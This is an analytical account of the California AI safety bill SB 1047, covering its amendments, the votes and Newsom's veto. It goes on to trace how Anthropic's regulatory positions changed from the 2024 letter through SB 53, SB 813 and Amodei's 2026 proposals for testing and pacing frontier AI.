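Politicians and trade groups that had opposed the bill still opposed it after the August amendments. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly, on 19 August. They acknowledged that the new version was clearer and more flexible, but said there were still "substantial problems" with how the bill was constructed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated the day after Amodei's letter, called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. A coalition of technology groups also asked Newsom to veto the bill. According to the R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic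 differ on California's AI safety bill*, they considered it "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after the amendments.

### The votes

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Another 13 members who had answered the roll that morning did not vote. Speaker Rivas voted for the bill despite the letter from Congress. Buffy Wicks, to whom Anthropic had sent its July conditions, also voted for it. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy.

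Some early reports gave different vote counts. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* put the Assembly vote at 41 to 9. Wiener's office reported an Assembly vote of 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and a Senate vote of 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Members can add or change votes after the first count, which probably explains most of the differences.

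The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. Eight more senators voted against the bill in August, although the amendments had made it easier on developers. The bill's opponents had three more months to reach senators before the August vote.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he accepted that California needed safety rules for AI, but he said SB 1047 went about it in the wrong way. Amodei had discussed most of the same issues in August:

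| Issue | Newsom's veto message | Amodei's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Covering only the largest models | A flaw. Smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous or more so, and the public might get a "false sense of security". | An advantage. The rules would apply to large developers and mostly spare small ones. |
| Where a model is used | The bill ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting. | Not discussed. Amodei was concerned with what people could do with a powerful model. |
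| Innovation | The bill might hold it back. | The amendments had greatly reduced this worry. |
| A fast-changing field | Regulation has to be adaptable. | Regulation has to be "very adaptable", but the amended bill was probably still worth having. |

Anthropic and Newsom disagreed most clearly about how large a model had to be for the bill to cover it. In July Anthropic had asked that the state be able to raise the thresholds, so that the bill would cover fewer models over time. Newsom objected that it covered too few. He was right that there was a gap, because the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

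It was an odd reason for a veto, though, because most of the bill's opponents had complained about the burden on small developers, and covering small models would have made that burden heavier. Newsom could also have signed the bill and asked the legislature for a second one on smaller models. His objection is strongest as an argument about false confidence, since people who believed the first bill had solved the problem might not have pushed for a second.

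Newsom's point about where models are used makes sense for many kinds of harm. A system that helps decide who gets a loan or a medical treatment probably needs closer attention than one that drafts emails. But Amodei was worried about people using AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Such people would not tell regulators what they were doing, so the company that trains the model has to take precautions beforehand.

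Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology free of binding restrictions from American policymakers, especially given the "continuing paralysis" of Congress (Fortune, 2024). Newsom announced that he would work on new proposals with outside experts, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

### Whether the letter made a difference

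There is good evidence that Anthropic's July letter influenced the bill. Wiener told Zeff that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* also named Anthropic among the stakeholders whose views had led to the amendments. Wiener made these changes before Amodei wrote to Newsom, so neither account is evidence of the August letter's influence.

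The evidence for the August letter is much weaker. The Assembly voted a week after Amodei sent it, but the bill had already cleared its last committee and might well have passed anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes Devon Mathis, a Republican who voted for the bill, telling the Assembly that "you have to put guardrails" on AI companies, a view he could have reached without Anthropic. Wiener's office announced the votes in the first and second of its press releases, which cited the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers. Neither release mentioned Anthropic, whose letter was harder to quote than an endorsement would have been.

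Amodei had told Newsom that SB 1047 was probably worth having, but Newsom vetoed it. The letter may have made the decision harder, or the doubts Amodei expressed in it may have made a veto easier to defend, but Newsom's stated reasons don't show either. Some of the bill's supporters blamed wealthy investors close to the governor, such as Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom fight off a recall in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. Those ties suggest a plausible motive, but they aren't direct evidence that Newsom changed his mind, or why.

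## What became of the letter's positions, October 2024 to December 2026

In October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, a post that reworked the principles in Amodei's letter for a wider audience and urged governments to act on AI within eighteen months. The post kept the letter's three essentials but reworded them and changed the substance of one.

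On transparency, Amodei had said that only the end result mattered. Anthropic now asked specifically that companies publish plans like its Responsible Scaling Policy, publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and accept some check on the accuracy of both.

The position on incentives changed more. Amodei had suggested stronger liability, private regulators or the regulation of insurance. The October post named none of these and gave more direct examples: regulators could list the threats a plan must address or "simply specify the standards" it must meet, and they could hold a company to account if its plan was obviously worse than the best in the industry. A regulator doing this would be judging plans before anyone was hurt, which Anthropic had asked California three months earlier not to do. But Anthropic wrote that it was unsure which mechanism was best, so it was considering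 more options rather than committing to a new one.

Anthropic replaced the letter's phrase "minimize collateral damage" with "simplicity and focus". It repeated the warning about burdensome or illogical rules but left out the letter's complaint about SB 1047's supporters. It said it had been "positive about [SB 1047] overall" but that the bill was imperfect and had not gained the support of enough of the people it needed.

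In the post, Anthropic also answered Newsom's main objection, without naming him. It argued that regulating AI by use makes little sense for a chatbot that anyone can use for almost anything, and that the underlying model is easier to track because training one takes so much money and hardware. It added that rules should neither favor nor penalize models for being open, a subject Amodei's letter had not addressed.

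### SB 53

In 2025 Anthropic concentrated on transparency. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He had seen this with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the effort. He argued that disclosure would produce evidence for better-targeted laws later. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois bill and a federal transparency standard.

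Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Wiener wrote this bill too, drawing on advice from an expert group Newsom had assembled.

| Subject | Amended SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish a redacted plan with nine required elements. The plan must amount to reasonable care. | Publish a framework describing how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. No standard for how good it must be. |
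| Test results | Keep detailed records | Publish a summary of risk assessments before releasing a powerful new model |
| Honesty | Bans misleading statements that already broke other state law | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and penalizes companies that break their own framework |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor, from 2026 | None |
| Liability | Ties the developer's liability for harm to the quality of its plan | No new liability for harm. Fines of up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm. |
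| Whistleblowers | Covers employees generally, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Covers breaches of the law and serious dangers from catastrophic risk, but mainly for employees who work on safety risks |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The 15-day deadline is the one Anthropic had requested in July 2024 but did not get. The whistleblower rules also moved toward what it had wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who could use the protections, which Anthropic simply called "clear".

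SB 53 secures one of the three benefits Amodei saw in SB 1047, honest and published safety plans, and gives the public more information about test results than SB 1047 would have. It does little for deterrence. The developer in the earlier power-grid example, which followed its weak plan faithfully, would probably owe no fine under SB 53, although the victims could still sue for negligence under ordinary law. SB 53 partly preserves the third benefit, the push for safety research. Companies can study and copy each other's published work, but the law has no reasonable-care standard under which one company's better test would make its rivals' plans look worse.

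SB 53 therefore looks a lot like Anthropic's July 2024 proposal without the liability. A company can comply by publishing a very weak plan, which is the weakness Amodei had seen in transparency alone. Yet the improvements Anthropic asked for did not include liability. The company wanted more detail about tests, a threshold that would not miss powerful models, and regulators who could update the rules. The last request was a change from July 2024, when Anthropic had wanted California's agency to have no power except to raise the thresholds.

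### "Prescriptive technical mandates"

In the endorsement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This criticism of the previous year's efforts is hard to reconcile with the letter, in which Amodei told Newsom that the details of a company's safety plan would be "up to them".

The phrase fits the July version of SB 1047 fairly well, but not the version Amodei wrote about. The prescriptive parts that remained after the August amendments were mainly the list of required elements and the state's binding rules for auditors, and these were more about procedure than technology.

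The two statements are strictly compatible, since a bill can contain bad mandates and still do more good than harm, and "last year's efforts" could mean all the drafts together. But someone who read only the endorsement would not guess that Anthropic had leaned toward the final version of SB 1047. Anthropic hoped that Newsom, who had vetoed that bill, would sign the new one, so it had an obvious reason to stress the differences. Amodei later wrote in a footnote to the June 2026 essay that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, which is closer to the letter.

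### Outside auditors

SB 53 left out auditors, which Amodei had named in 2024 as one way to keep regulation adaptable. California returned to the idea with SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney. Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, according to the text in GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026). McNerney's office says the law creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI models and systems. They must be independent of the companies they assess and have suitable expertise and credible methods. GovOps, whose power over auditors under SB 1047 had worried Amodei, directs the framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

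Earlier versions of SB 813 were closer to Amodei's suggestion of using private regulators as an incentive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that would have protected a developer from civil liability if an approved private body certified its model. By May 2025, certification would have created only a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

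Neither reward remains in the summary from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The enacted law could increase the supply of qualified auditors, but it gives a careless company little reason to hire one. Hadfield and Clark's scheme, which Amodei had cited, depended on making companies choose a private regulator.

A Massachusetts proposal went further. Yearly audits had been one of Amodei's main worries about SB 1047, and this proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The article also reported that Anthropic was at odds with other big technology firms over the proposal. Amodei later listed Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic had pushed for something stronger than SB 53.

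### Blocking a model before it does harm

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. He wrote that the risks were now "clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how dangerous frontier models could be for cybersecurity. He proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the others. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

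On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. He still opposed a pause, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. Under the proposal, as Stanton (2026) describes it in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. The government could stop a model's training or release if the danger to the public was unacceptable, provided it followed a well-defined administrative process.

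| Date | What Anthropic was willing to let government do before any harm |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Make companies publish honest safety plans, and act against imminent catastrophes |
| August 2024 | Also seek injunctions and shape the rules for audits, though Amodei had misgivings about both |
| October 2024 | Possibly set standards that safety plans must meet |
| September 2025 | Fine companies that break their published commitments |
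| June 2026 | Require outside testing, and block or reverse a release |
| November 2026 | Also block training and internal use, and make companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one |

There is a good case that this was the progression Amodei had described in 2024. He had written that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, as they did for aircraft and cars. In June 2026, 22 months later, he compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs and proposed rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. He also wanted government-authorized private organizations to be able to do the testing, much like the private regulators he had suggested to Newsom.

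Amodei himself defended this reading in early December 2026, in a reply on X to a critic who had questioned Anthropic's record. He wrote that Anthropic had always presented SB 53 as a beginning, that nobody had pressured it to go beyond transparency, and that his June essay had said the rules would need to become stricter over time. The full text of the reply appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

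But Amodei's reason for supporting stricter rules changed. In 2024 he expected them to become appropriate once best practices were better established. In 2026 he argued for them mainly on the grounds that the danger had arrived, though some of the practices were still barely established. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote in October that the ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

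SB 1047's definition of critical harm already covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting with little human oversight, which are close to three of the four risks in Amodei's June proposal. This also weakens his argument that the risks were too unclear in 2024. It was unclear then how to test for them and what precautions worked. That was a reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to deny the state any power to stop a plainly dangerous release.

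On the whole, this looks more like a change of mind that the letter had left room for than a plan Amodei was carrying out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that came before Part 2, Amodei (2026) says fairly directly that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that the pace itself had to slow. Nothing in the letter anticipated a government power to stop training.

His attitude to the courts also changed. In 2024 he called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach". In the December post he argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because nobody makes it explain its decisions, and that one that has to justify them, to a court for example, tends to be more rigorous. He named no agency as evidence. The injunctions in SB 1047 would have provided roughly this kind of check, since the Attorney General would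 have had to persuade a judge.

### The forecasts

Amodei's forecast of serious misuse in as little as one to three years covers August 2025 to August 2027. By June 2026 he considered the risk of cyberattacks real, writing that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. This supports his earlier view of where the technology was heading, but it is his own assessment and describes potential disruption rather than serious misuse that has already happened.

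In October 2024 Anthropic judged that frontier models gave people only a little more help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than existing software and the internet did, though the advantage was growing quickly. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks, so he still placed them in the future. His forecast runs until August 2027, and because he wrote "as little as", a year without biological misuse would not prove it wrong.

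Amodei was right to doubt that Congress would act. More than two years after the letter, Stanton reported that AI legislation in the United States had "largely stalled", while Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the states had led. Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to act, but they would probably need President Trump's signature.

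Anthropic has been less consistent about how federal and state law should fit together. In October 2024 it wrote that a federal law could override state ones. By November 2026 Amodei wanted a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

### The argument over SB 1047, two years later

Between those two statements, Anthropic drew criticism on the same question when a draft federal bill it had shared with a few congressional offices was leaked in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive after years as the laboratory best known for promoting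 safety. Mowshowitz, who had been grateful for the 2024 letter, thought that offering such a draft as late as September was "a very bad sign".

Amodei admitted in December that the draft's limits on state law were too broad. He wrote that he had not read the draft because the company was not making a serious push to pass it. He contrasted this with SB 1047, which he had read repeatedly and spent hours a day on for several weeks.

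His account of 2024 adds a good deal to the public record. He wrote most of the July letter, although Hank Dempsey signed it. After the August letter, he called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position. He now describes the August letter as "cautious support", the phrase some reporters used at the time.

He also said Anthropic had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and Anthropic did not count itself as large. It therefore asked the other companies about their objections and tried to find a version they would accept. He believes the effort nearly worked, but the companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Some of Anthropic's requests in July may have reflected other companies' concerns, which may help explain why it asked for more then than it seemed to need in August.

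Amodei thinks safety advocates misread the politics and unintentionally helped create the coalition that fought AI regulation in 2025 and 2026, by pushing too strong a bill and making the debate too partisan. His own account gives some reason to doubt this. The large companies also rejected the weaker bill, and an investor threatened Anthropic for not opposing it outright, so it is not obvious that a more modest bill would have prevented this opposition. The account is also one participant's, written two years later to defend his company.

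Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a more basic objection, which applies to the 2024 letter as much as to the 2026 essays. He doubted that the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution, but he asks critics to give weight to what Anthropic has learned from training and releasing models, as he asked Newsom to do in 2024.
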